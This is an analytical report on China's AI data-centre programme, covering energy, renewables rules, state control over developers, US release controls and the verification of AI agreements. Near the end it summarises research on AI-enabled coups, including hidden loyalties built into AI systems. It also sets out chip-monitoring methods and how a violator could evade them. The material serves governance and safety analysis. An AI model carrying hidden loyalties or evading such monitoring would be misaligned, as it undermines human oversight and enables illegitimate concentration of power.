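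Power costs data-centre operators far less than chips and buildings, but its price still matters to them once those are paid for. High electricity prices and limits on energy use are likely to hold back new capacity in the Yangtze delta. BloombergNEF expects the north and north-west to overtake the established eastern cities by 2028 and to have a third of the country's working capacity by 2030.

### The 80 percent rule

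In July 2024, the NDRC and other agencies issued *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data centres. It set a target for new data centres in the hub regions to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. The NDRC's 2025 guidance on green certificates called for these centres to go beyond 80 percent. For other data centres, it asked only that the green share match the national average target for renewables by 2030.

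Official documents from 2024 and 2025 set an 80 percent renewable electricity level only for new data centres in hub regions. Reuters reports in *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, that the authorities want renewables to supply 80 percent of the whole sector's electricity by 2030, up from 11 percent in 2023. This broader goal is either a later decision or a loose description of the rule.

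Enforcement has been light. Under a July 2025 notice from the NDRC and the National Energy Administration (NEA), *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025), officials would measure an industry's green share mainly by certificates. For 2025, they would formally assess aluminium smelters but only monitor steel, cement, polysilicon and new data centres in hub regions. According to China Policy's *new measures extend renewable consumption targets beyond electricity* (2026), new measures took effect on 1 August 2026, and officials will phase in assessment by industry through annual policies.

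A green certificate records that a wind or solar farm produced 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Suppose a data centre in Ulanqab runs through a windless winter night on electricity from a coal plant. Its owner can buy certificates for electricity that a solar farm in another province generated at noon in June, and report the night's electricity as green. The purchase gives the solar farm extra income, which may help finance more solar farms, but it does not change how much coal the plant burned that night.

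Certificates remain the most common way for Chinese data centres to meet the requirement, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. Operators also sign contracts for renewable power through the public grid, install rooftop solar panels and build lines to nearby wind farms. A reported share of 80 percent can therefore describe very different arrangements. *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge* (Yuan and Guo, 2026) cites officials at Horinger who say their data centres use more than 80 percent green power, but it gives no breakdown by method. At Zhongwei in Ningxia, the share in 2025 was just over 65 percent, according to Huanqiu. That does not necessarily break the rule, because the park also has older data centres.

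### Direct lines and batteries

A direct line is the clearest way to show that a data centre physically uses renewable power. The NDRC and NEA's 2025 notice defines it as a dedicated connection from a wind, solar or biomass plant to one customer, with supply that inspectors can trace. The customer may also be connected to the public grid. In 2026 the two agencies extended the scheme to groups of customers. Pan and Baptista reported for Reuters in June that the new five-year energy plan encourages direct lines for data centres.

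A data centre with a "direct" renewable supply can also draw power from other sources. For groups of customers, direct renewables must cover at least 30 percent of annual consumption, rising to 35 percent by 2030, according to GMT8 Press' *Two departments* (2026). The customers must also use at least 60 percent of what the plants could generate, which discourages developers from building a large wind farm beside a small data centre and selling most of the output elsewhere.

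The best-documented project is at Zhongwei, where the state-owned power company Datang runs four dedicated lines from a 500-megawatt solar farm to a group of data centres. The Next Web's *China wants its green power wired straight into the data centre* (2026) gives the expected output as 970 million kilowatt-hours a year and the data centres' forecast demand as 2.29 billion:

0.97 TWh ÷ 2.29 TWh ≈ 42%

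Datang planned to connect 1.5 gigawatts of wind by September 2026, which would raise annual output to 4.3 terawatt-hours, nearly twice the demand. But an annual surplus does not guarantee enough power at every hour. The data centres need about 260 megawatts on average. The solar farm can produce almost double that at noon but nothing at night, so the site depends on storage or the grid when the night is still.

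Batteries can cover a few hours without wind or sun. One computing base in Ulanqab has 200 megawatts of wind, 100 megawatts of solar and a battery that can deliver 45 megawatts for four hours. A one-gigawatt campus would need more than 130 such batteries to last a full day. Batteries are more useful for smoothing rapid swings in demand before they reach the grid. AI servers' power draw can change by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

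Grid companies have a reason to resist direct lines from generators to data centres. Data centres with these lines save money partly by avoiding grid fees, as China Daily (2026) reports of Hohhot's wind lines, but most still want the grid as a backup. Reuters's sources said grid companies worry about losing sales while they still have to recover the cost of their networks. If they raise their fees to compensate, other customers will pay for part of the data centres' cheap power.

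### Can data centres follow the wind?

A data centre could in principle adjust its demand by delaying work until the wind picks up, or by sending it to a site with spare power. The 2024 action plan encouraged operators to join such schemes. Wang Zelin of a State Grid research institute told Reuters that if operators could adjust 15 percent of their load, the grid would need significantly less expansion over the next three to five years.

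Pei Shanpeng, a director at the State Power Investment Corporation, was much less hopeful, saying that data centres "cannot really adjust power consumption load much" because their owners want to use expensive chips as intensively as possible. A rough calculation supports him. At the price Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, one H100-equivalent costs about $40,000, or about 90 cents an hour over five years. Its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour at Hohhot's price, if it needs as much power as the chips at VNET's Ulanqab campus, plus a fifth for cooling and losses. Leaving the chip idle for an hour therefore wastes about eight times as much money as it saves on power.

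Moving the work avoids that loss only if another site has idle chips, which also cost money to buy. The national computing network could help a little, for example by scheduling non-urgent jobs on older chips when power is plentiful. But one of the network's main purposes is to keep every chip busy, which would leave very little spare capacity for shifting work to match the supply of wind power.

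### What coal still supplies

Renewables generated more than 40 percent of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, a record, according to TechNode's *China's renewable energy generation surpasses 40% of total power output* (2026). Coal supplied most of the rest. Selvaraju and colleagues say that Chinese data centres rely mainly on the public grid and that coal plants provide the steady supply.

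The difference between physical and paper supply is large enough to matter for emissions. AlCircle's figures for a wind-powered aluminium town in Inner Mongolia imply that each kilowatt-hour of coal power emits about 0.77 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At that rate, if China's data centres used 329 TWh in 2030, they would emit about 50 million tonnes if coal physically supplied 20 percent of it, and about 150 million if coal supplied 60 percent. The second figure is probably a little high, since nuclear and gas plants supply some of the grid's non-renewable power. For comparison, the IEA projects that all the world's data centres will emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total.

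Outsiders cannot easily tell which case is closer to the truth. Tang's *4 trends to better understand China's data centers and their electricity demand* describes a Greenpeace study of 25 Chinese technology companies. Many of them are raising the renewable share of their electricity, but they usually publish company-wide totals, without separate figures for data centres. Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use* reports an International Telecommunication Union finding that digital companies in East Asia and the Pacific got 18.5 percent of their electricity from renewables, compared with 68 percent in North America. The American share depends heavily on contracts and certificates, so the gap in renewable electricity actually used may be much smaller.

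The official rules are less strict about water than about electricity. The 2024 plan limits the total electricity use of a new data centre in a hub region to 1.2 times what its computers use. It sets no numerical limit on water, but requires an assessment and encourages operators to use recycled supplies. Saving electricity can conflict with saving water, because evaporative cooling uses less electricity but consumes water. This is a problem in northern China, much of which is dry. Inner Mongolia has an advantage because for much of the year its data centres can use cold outdoor air for cooling, which saves both.

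### Is the aim to use up surplus wind and solar?

Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that Beijing now sees computing as a way to absorb surplus renewable power. The previous five-year energy plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build efficiently. The new one refers repeatedly to "computing power" as a source of electricity demand that planners should connect to clean energy. Curtailment is high in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which have the largest data-centre clusters. Ma adds that China's solar panel exports are causing friction abroad, so the government would like more customers for clean energy at home.

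The policy documents support Ma's reading. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a separate plan for renewables required developers, for the first time, to plan new data centres together with renewable projects. The data centres' locations are weaker evidence, because Inner Mongolia also has cheap land, cold air, coal plants and a short connection to Beijing, so companies might have built there even without curtailment.

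The larger problem is that data centres may be poorly suited to absorbing curtailed power, which comes in bursts and is too scarce in any one place. If a solar farm like Zhongwei's loses 5 percent of its output, the lost electricity would run a data centre of only about 5 megawatts. Running a one-gigawatt site on curtailed solar power alone would take the losses from roughly 90 gigawatts of solar farms, plus enough storage to spread them over the year. A new data centre therefore needs far more power than the surplus provides, and its constant demand can increase coal use in calm weather.

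Data centres can still help by giving new wind farms a large, local customer. But BloombergNEF's figure for their total electricity use in 2030 is less than a tenth of what China already generates from renewables in a year. Aluminium smelters also compete for the same power. In the Inner Mongolian city of Holingol, smelters pay 0.15 to 0.18 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about half the price in Hohhot. Reuters's sources thought smelters were a better match for renewable suppliers than data centres because their peak demand is easier to predict. Absorbing surplus power looks like a real motive for the programme, but data centres alone will not use up the surplus.

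### What host regions gain

Construction brings visible business. A food-stall owner in Ulanqab told Bloomberg that hundreds of workers came every day. *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that residents of Guizhou's Gui'an zone told AFP about a new main road, better trade and jobs close to home. These accounts are plausible, but people in China have good reason not to criticise central government policy to a foreign reporter.

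The lasting gains are less certain because a finished data centre employs few people for the money it costs. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University told AFP that officials hope data centres will attract other digital industries, but that immediate benefits "have been elusive". Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, while its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to DSET, a Taiwanese research institute. Many things besides data centres affect a province's wages, so this is only suggestive. Guizhou also has one of the heaviest debt burdens of any province, partly because it built infrastructure and offered incentives to attract investors.

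Inner Mongolia is trying to keep more of the value. In August 2026 it signed 12 projects worth 186 billion yuan, including data centres and factories that make computing and electrical equipment. If built, the factories would probably create more permanent jobs than the data centres.

### American developers wait for the grid

In the United States the main constraint is the wait for a grid connection. Utilities have to study each request and often have to build new lines or substations, and many developers are applying at once. Some have decided to generate their own power from gas, as xAI did for Colossus 2. The IEA expects such on-site plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite tracking indicated that work had started on only about a fifth of the American projects by early 2026.

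Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power from gas on site, but this is expensive. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so its owner has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site uses, or 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts for a one-gigawatt campus. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so developers may have to wait for turbines instead.

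Data centres could raise household bills, one of the objections behind the industry's ballot defeats in November 2026, but higher bills are not inevitable. Utilities that build power stations and lines for data centres may spread the cost across all their customers. Developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and increase their use slowly, which can leave other customers paying for unused equipment. Where a grid has spare capacity, however, a large and steady customer can lower the average price by sharing the fixed costs. Much depends on whether regulators make data centres pay for the upgrades they require. In China the government sets household electricity prices, so grid companies and industrial customers are more likely to bear such costs first.

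### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Cheap power makes up for only a small part of the difference in chip costs. At VNET's Ulanqab campus, running one H100-equivalent constantly for a year takes about 18,900 kilowatt-hours, including cooling and losses, which costs about $1,000 at Hohhot's price. The same computing takes about 8,500 kilowatt-hours at OpenAI's Abilene site. Abilene's operator would therefore have to pay almost 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice Hohhot's price, for its electricity bill to be as high.

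On Epoch AI's assumed prices, one H100-equivalent of computing costs about $24,000 more with Huawei's Ascend 950DT than with Nvidia's B300. Even free electricity would not close that gap, because it would save the Chinese operator only about $5,000 per H100-equivalent over five years. The saving would be even smaller if the 950DT uses less power than the older chips at Ulanqab, as it probably does.

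China benefits more from having plenty of power than from the price of it. An American developer with a one-gigawatt connection needs the most efficient chips it can get, because a second gigawatt might take years to arrive. A Chinese developer in a region with enough power can install twice as many weaker chips and accept the larger bill. The new chips for the 2030 target would use 100 to 135 TWh, about 5 percent of the growth in demand that the IEA expects in China anyway. Abundant power lets China use nearly every AI chip it can make or buy, but does not increase the supply of chips.

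## How much control over AI developers does the programme give the Chinese state?

The programme gives officials considerable influence over where Chinese companies build data centres and which chips go into them, but much less over what developers train. Officials can delay a site, hold up its electricity or steer scarce chips to favoured companies. Developers can instead rent computing from private data-centre owners or use data centres abroad. By ChinaTalk's estimates, more than a third of the computing available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 was in other countries. The state had strong powers over technology companies long before it planned a national computing network, so the programme mainly adds earlier and more detailed control over hardware. China does not appear to use that control to make large training runs safer.

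### The levers

| Lever | How officials can use it | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Site approval | Central bodies must approve large projects before construction and can steer them to a hub region | Rent finished space, or build abroad |
| Operating licence | Companies that sell data-centre space or cloud services need a telecoms licence, which officials can delay | Rent from a landlord that already has one |
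| Energy permit | Planners review a project's energy use before construction, and a state-owned grid company has to connect it | Move to a province with spare power |
| Finance | State banks lend, public funds buy shares and cities pay subsidies | Use profits, or sell shares to private investors |
| State carriers as landlords | A carrier can choose its tenants and could give some jobs priority | Use another landlord, since the carriers own only a third of capacity |
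| Allocation of computing | Officials influence import licences, chip production and subsidised computing time | Rent chips in other countries |

Most of these levers are strongest before a data centre opens, because a slow permit doesn't threaten a company whose machines are already running. But Alibaba and ByteDance want more capacity every year, so they have to keep applying for approvals, and officials can take their past behaviour into account.

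Finance matters most for smaller developers, because Tencent and Alibaba can pay for much of their own construction. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on investors expecting the state to support it. Central and local governments are also seeking shares in AI start-ups. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because state ownership can drive away foreign customers. Bank lending reaches more companies than share purchases do. In the same forum on the Five-Year Plan as Schaefer, Paul Triolo noted that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. A loan gives officials less say than a shareholding does, but a company that needs its loan renewed has a reason to stay in their favour.

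### What officials told companies in 2025

The best evidence that officials have used these levers on leading AI companies is the May 2025 report by The Information. It said that over the previous two months officials had told some of China's largest technology companies to expect closer oversight of their AI data centres and chips. The officials wanted new data centres built in specific places where the authorities could see more of the companies' operations. Companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licences, a risk for Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu.

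The account relies on two people involved in the conversations, and no ministry appears to have published such an instruction. How much information officials wanted is also unclear. Newsquawk's *China tightens control over AI Data Centers, according to The Information* (2025) describes the aim as ensuring that data centres were fully used. To check this, officials need to know how many racks hold machines and how busy those machines are. Those figures don't show whether a chip is training a model or answering users, or whether the model is dangerous. Officials may have wanted only these figures, since many new data centres were partly idle at the time. But officials who already receive usage reports could later ask for more detail.

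The threat was probably serious, because delays are expensive and Chinese developers are short of computing capacity. Its effect on where companies built is less clear. Private companies have since invested heavily in Inner Mongolia, but cheap electricity and the short distance to Beijing would have attracted many of them anyway.

### Who gets the chips

The state probably has the most control over developers through the allocation of chips, because a developer can find another building more easily than another 10,000 accelerators. Graylin and colleagues report that Triolo expects SMIC to expand its advanced production in Shanghai, and the government to help decide how much of it Huawei and other chip designers get. This affects developers indirectly, since a developer that has adapted its software to another designer's chips may have to wait for them or adapt it again if officials favour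 Huawei. Officials have more direct control over imports of Nvidia's H200, because they use licences to decide how many chips each buyer can bring in.

Governments also help developers get computing power. MERICS describes subsidies that help small developers pay for it. It also describes a Beijing city partnership that opens public data to selected companies, the stronger of which are expected to share their computing power. The provincial Peng Cheng Lab provided infrastructure for Huawei's early PanGu models. The new Five-Year Plan extends this approach by supporting government purchases of computing services and leasing of computing power, partly to lower costs for small companies. A start-up that depends on such help has a strong reason to work on what officials want.

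Some Chinese scientists want the state to go further. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that competition between a hundred models had spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

The Five-Year Plan doesn't adopt that advice. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, another contributor to Schaefer's forum, points out that the plan promises leading companies "greater autonomy" on state-funded technology projects, including the choice of technical methods, partners and spending. A government about to take over research at those companies would be unlikely to promise this. But the plan gives few details, and officials could interpret "autonomy" narrowly.

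The plan also supports public cloud services to improve efficiency, because large cloud companies keep scarce chips busier than thousands of small server rooms do. Schaefer cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28 percent in China, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. If more organisations rent from Alibaba Cloud or Huawei Cloud, officials will also have fewer companies to ask about who is using AI chips.

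### Local governments weaken central control

Central officials have warned local governments against wasteful data centres for years. In July 2025 Xi Jinping cautioned against excessive local investment in AI. A month later Zhang Kailin of the NDRC said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI and wanted provinces to build on their own strengths instead of copying each other, according to Fortune. The NDRC was still promising to reduce waste in the computing buildout almost a year later, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).

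The repetition suggests that many local officials weren't complying, and their incentives help explain why. Graylin and colleagues say superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A new data centre helps with several of these in the year it is announced, while low use may become obvious only after the official has moved to another post.

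Competition between cities gives developers some bargaining power. If one city attaches unwelcome conditions to a project, another may offer land, subsidies and access to its leaders. To limit this, the Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly construction", which Schaefer interprets as Beijing reasserting its authority over where capacity goes. Beijing can enforce that authority through central approval of large projects. Smaller projects are harder to control, and a company can often divide a large project into phases.

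### Safety rules without a computing threshold

Control over data centres could help a government make AI safer. Officials could require tests for dangerous abilities before any very large training run, then refuse chips or electricity to companies that did not comply. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. VNET's Ulanqab campus could do that many in about a day at its full rated speed, so an annual inspection could easily miss such a run. Continuous reports from data centres would give a government a much better chance of noticing it.

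No published Chinese law or regulation appears to impose safety duties based on how much computing is used to train a model. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* lists the main rules, which include general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media such as deepfakes) and generative AI. The generative AI rules of 2023 apply to services offered to the public in China and focus on prohibited or politically sensitive content. They largely exclude a developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only inside the company, however many chips the training took.

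Language partly explains the difference in focus. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have used it more often for public order and social stability than for the loss of human control over AI. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that in practice safety meant security and control of information. Developers mostly treated safety as compliance. Several argued that US chip controls make this worse, because a company short of computing power is more likely to cut testing. Testing does compete with training for chips, although the argument also suits people who want the controls lifted.

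Chinese thinking on AI safety is changing, but the institutions that work on it have limited power despite their technical ability. Xi discussed AI safety in a speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built one of the country's strongest systems for testing models. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a private developer's model before release, or that a bad test result would affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it could end up evaluating its competitors' work.

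A national AI law could fill some of these gaps, but progress has been slow. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). That year Chinese legal scholars proposed an unofficial model law that would require licences for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. In March 2026 the legislature was still promising more research on the subject, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported.

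The plans became more specific in May 2026, when the State Council confirmed that it was working on a "comprehensive" AI law and promised faster legislation on data, computing power and algorithms (Zhang, *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*). The list also includes property rights and supply chains, so the rules on computing power could just as well cover access and ownership as set a safety threshold. The legislature adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities on 6 November (People's Daily Online, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), but no AI law appears to have passed by early December.

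Regulators may wait before intervening. Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California, also writing in Schaefer's forum, describes the Five-Year Plan's "trigger-based regulation" as letting a technology develop and intervening quickly once a concrete risk appears. This approach worked fairly well for internet companies, although sudden interventions frightened investors. It is less suited to an AI model that could do serious harm before regulators noticed.

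Officials can also control models by means other than data-centre policy. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. At about the same time, developers told Graylin that no one had pressed them to stop publishing their models' weights, the trained parameters needed to run them. The limits may have been narrower than the reports implied, or officials may not yet have told the developers about them.

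### Washington's control over releases

The US government has no national plan for the location of AI data centres, yet in 2026 it intervened more openly in the release of particular models than Beijing did. On 2 June President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered based on classified tests of their hacking ability, rather than on how much computing went into them. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

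Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the Commerce Department used export controls, and the models returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to making this "the long-term default".

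Just Security argued that a president could not lawfully create a mandatory licensing scheme without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. In China, by contrast, a company has little prospect of defeating the central government in court. But US companies' legal protection is limited, because the administration could use existing export-control powers instead. A company that expects to need official goodwill may also comply without going to court, as OpenAI did.

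The American system is also hard for outsiders to examine. The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

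Early government access to models can make releases safer, but it can also give politicians power over developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to hold up a developer's revenue could demand concessions unrelated to safety. The same concern applies to Chinese officials who control permits and chips. Washington exerts pressure mostly when a finished model is about to be released, while Beijing also does so when a company wants to build.

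### What is known about military access

Very little public evidence shows how the Chinese military uses the programme's data centres. No published plan for the national computing network appears to reserve capacity for the armed forces or describe how they would request it. Military planners would have reasons to keep such arrangements secret, so the lack of any mention in public documents is only weak evidence that none exist.

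China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, presumably including data centres, after it orders a mobilisation. Legislators are revising the law. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the draft under review in August clarifies what mobilisation means and sets rules for collecting, using and protecting related data. Xinhua's summary does not mention data centres or AI chips.

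Military access in peacetime mostly has to be inferred. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian and military organisations to share technology, and MERICS notes that Western governments have examined Chinese AI companies' part in it. State carriers would probably find it hard to refuse a military customer. A scheduling platform that can send a hospital's job to a spare data centre could also send one from an army laboratory. This makes military use plausible, but doesn't show how much occurs or whether the programme has increased it. The armed forces may also prefer to do secret work on their own computers rather than on a network shared with thousands of business users.

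The US military's role is better documented than the Chinese military's in one respect, because the June order names the NSA, part of the Department of War, as the body that decides which private models the government should see early. This does not mean that the US military has more access to computing than the Chinese military does.

### Would one national project be safer?

If Beijing used all its leverage, it could merge China's leading developers into one centralised national project, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. A centralised project is a single organisation that does all of a country's most advanced training, unlike a licensing system or a network that shares chips among many developers. Supporters hope that such a project would end dangerous competition between companies, protect models better and give the public one body to hold responsible.

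*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines whether Western countries should centralise AGI development in a single project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The paper's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it describes this conclusion as very uncertain. Several of its premises would be different for China.

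Companies that fear losing to a competitor are under pressure to skip safety work, and merging them would remove some of that pressure. But regulation could reduce it too, and competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's models or try to look more responsible. Competition probably improves safety less in China, where developers treat safety mainly as compliance, so a merger there would lose less of this benefit than an American one. It would make models safer only if the people in charge cared about more than controlling information.

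Competition between countries is a stronger argument against a merger. In Forethought's analysis, a country with a large lead has room to slow down at a dangerous moment. Pooling American chips could increase the US lead, unless China responded by pooling its own. A Chinese merger would reduce that lead and give Washington a reason to speed up. It could give a single Chinese developer much more computing power, but China would still trail the US overall. At the end of 2025, all the AI chips in China together had only about as much computing power as OpenAI's, and many were serving users, or were too far apart and too different to train one model efficiently.

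How much a single project improves security depends on what there is to steal. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the state's best security experts, but it is also a more attractive target. If it is big enough, it may have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller projects would. Anyone can download the weights of many leading Chinese models, so protecting these from theft achieves little. Better security would matter for a project that kept its models secret, and reported plans to restrict overseas access suggest that Beijing may want more secrecy in future. Even then, running the project across dozens of connected data centres would lose some of the advantage of having only one organisation to defend.

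A single responsible body helps only if people outside it can question its decisions. Forethought notes that a government could give a single project formal checks and balances, but that its leaders could remove them more easily than they could remove a real competitor. This problem is worse in China because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. A merger would make it clear who was responsible for an accident, but there might be nobody able to act on it.

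Rising costs might lead developers to merge without an order from Beijing. Forethought argues that higher costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one, since two can survive if the revenue from advanced AI is more than double the cost of developing it. That condition is harder to meet in China, where text chatbots earn little, according to Graylin and colleagues. The field is already narrowing. The Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on show in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. If developers cannot pay for training from their revenue, the state will have more say over which of them survive.

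The gravest objection is that a centralised project could help a small group seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse. AI could weaken this check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
- Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that later run government or military equipment.
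- A few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

All three require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to depend on it. A single project increases the danger because it has no equally capable competitor to discover a hidden loyalty or sell similar models to everyone else.

The argument also applies to autocracies, but the danger is somewhat different in China. The Party leadership already holds power, so one risk is that a faction or a single leader uses AI against the rest of the leadership. Another is that the leadership could stop needing the cooperation of millions of officials and soldiers, and that need is one of the few remaining limits on its power. Forethought's remedies, such as stronger oversight by legislatures, are designed for democracies and would be hard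 to apply in China. Chinese leaders might still want to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, because they have their own reasons to fear a coup.

Several Chinese companies develop advanced models, and many publish the weights. This offers some protection against exclusive access, and no official or executive has sole use of the country's best AI. The computing programme has not changed this. Export limits on the strongest models would reduce foreigners' access first. If developers also stopped publishing weights in China, access could shrink to a few companies and the officials who supervise them.

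## Would the programme make AI development in China easier for outsiders to monitor?

The programme would probably make China's largest data centres easier for outsiders to find but make AI development as a whole harder to monitor. Satellites can see big campuses in known hub regions, and one government approves them all. But these sites increasingly use Chinese chips, which leave no foreign sales records, and a national network would let developers spread work over many smaller sites. China and the United States began formal talks on AI in September 2026, but neither has announced any plan to inspect data centres or count chips.

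### What a verifier needs to know

A verifier checking an agreement on AI needs to know where the chips are, how many there are and what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a way to find out, which they adapted from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Each country would declare its large chip clusters and what it had used them for. The verifier would then check four claims:

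- The declared work took place as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- The country had no undeclared clusters.

A violator has to defeat only one of these checks, so the scheme is about as strong as the weakest one. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation at a known site and a 30 percent chance at a hidden one, a careful violator would choose the hidden site.

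The table sets out what each source of evidence could reveal about Chinese data centres.

| Method | Where the chips are | How many there are | What they are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good for large sites | Rough, and only if the chip type is known | Only whether the site seems to be running |
| Power data | Good if local figures are public | Rough | Total activity, but not its purpose |
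| Customs and sales records | Often only the first buyer | Fairly good for foreign chips, poor for Chinese ones | Nothing |
| Inspectors | Only sites they can enter | Very good | Partly, from records and interviews |
| Devices on or beside the chips | Only chips that have them | Only chips that have them | Potentially very good |

Satellite images can show that a data centre is coming months before it opens. At VNET's Ulanqab campus, Epoch AI saw that a ninth building had all its chillers and lacked only a roof, and concluded that it would probably open by the end of 2026. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public records as supplements to their main methods, because finding a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it.

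Devices could fill that gap. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, so that inspectors could check them against the developer's account. Baker and colleagues build on this idea but don't rely on it alone. They describe three technical methods:

- **Security features inside the chip.** The chip would run only approved system software, which could keep a record of its work.
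- **Network taps.** A device that both countries had examined would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared job.
- **Power meters and other sensors.** Inspectors would estimate how much computing a site had done and compare it with the declared total.

Developers would refuse any of these that exposed their models to a competitor. One solution is a small, jointly guarded group of computers that would take in the developer's data and output little more than a "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in chips to test a model confidentially.

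None of this equipment is ready for verifying compliance with a treaty. Huawei and Nvidia have both built or announced chips with some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies. Taps and meters avoid part of that problem because engineers could add them to existing machines, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

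The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and spying. They need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### How state direction could help

Large campuses take a long time to build, and the construction is easy to see. Huawei's Horinger site took 20 months from land clearing to first computing. Even an underground hall would have to release its heat somewhere. The three best-documented Chinese campuses have computing power equivalent to about 236,000 H100s, or 11 percent of MIIT's national total for June 2026. Inspectors could therefore cover about a tenth of the country's AI computing by visiting three sites, and that share could grow if the planned gigawatt campuses open.

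The programme also produces records that a verifier would want. Beijing already reviews large projects and tracks computing capacity, so it could probably list the large sites fairly quickly. A platform that sends jobs around a national network has to record which chips each job used and for how long, which is close to the declaration that Baker and colleagues have in mind. The state could falsify those records, but false entries would have to agree with the power-meter readings, the number of chips and what the staff told inspectors, and a national system would have a great many entries to keep consistent.

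State ownership would also make it easier to assign blame. When a rented data centre breaks a rule, the landlord, the customer and the government can each say they did not know. Beijing could hardly claim ignorance about a site that China Mobile ran for it. Baker and colleagues also count chips in many places as one cluster if a single body controls them. By that definition, an agreement could cover a centrally dispatched network as a whole, even if every site in it was too small to qualify on its own.

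These advantages depend on Beijing agreeing to share the information. Without an agreement, outsiders have only what they can see of the campuses and whatever figures officials choose to publish. Ulanqab's statistics bureau, for example, could stop releasing its electricity figures at any time.

### How it could make monitoring harder

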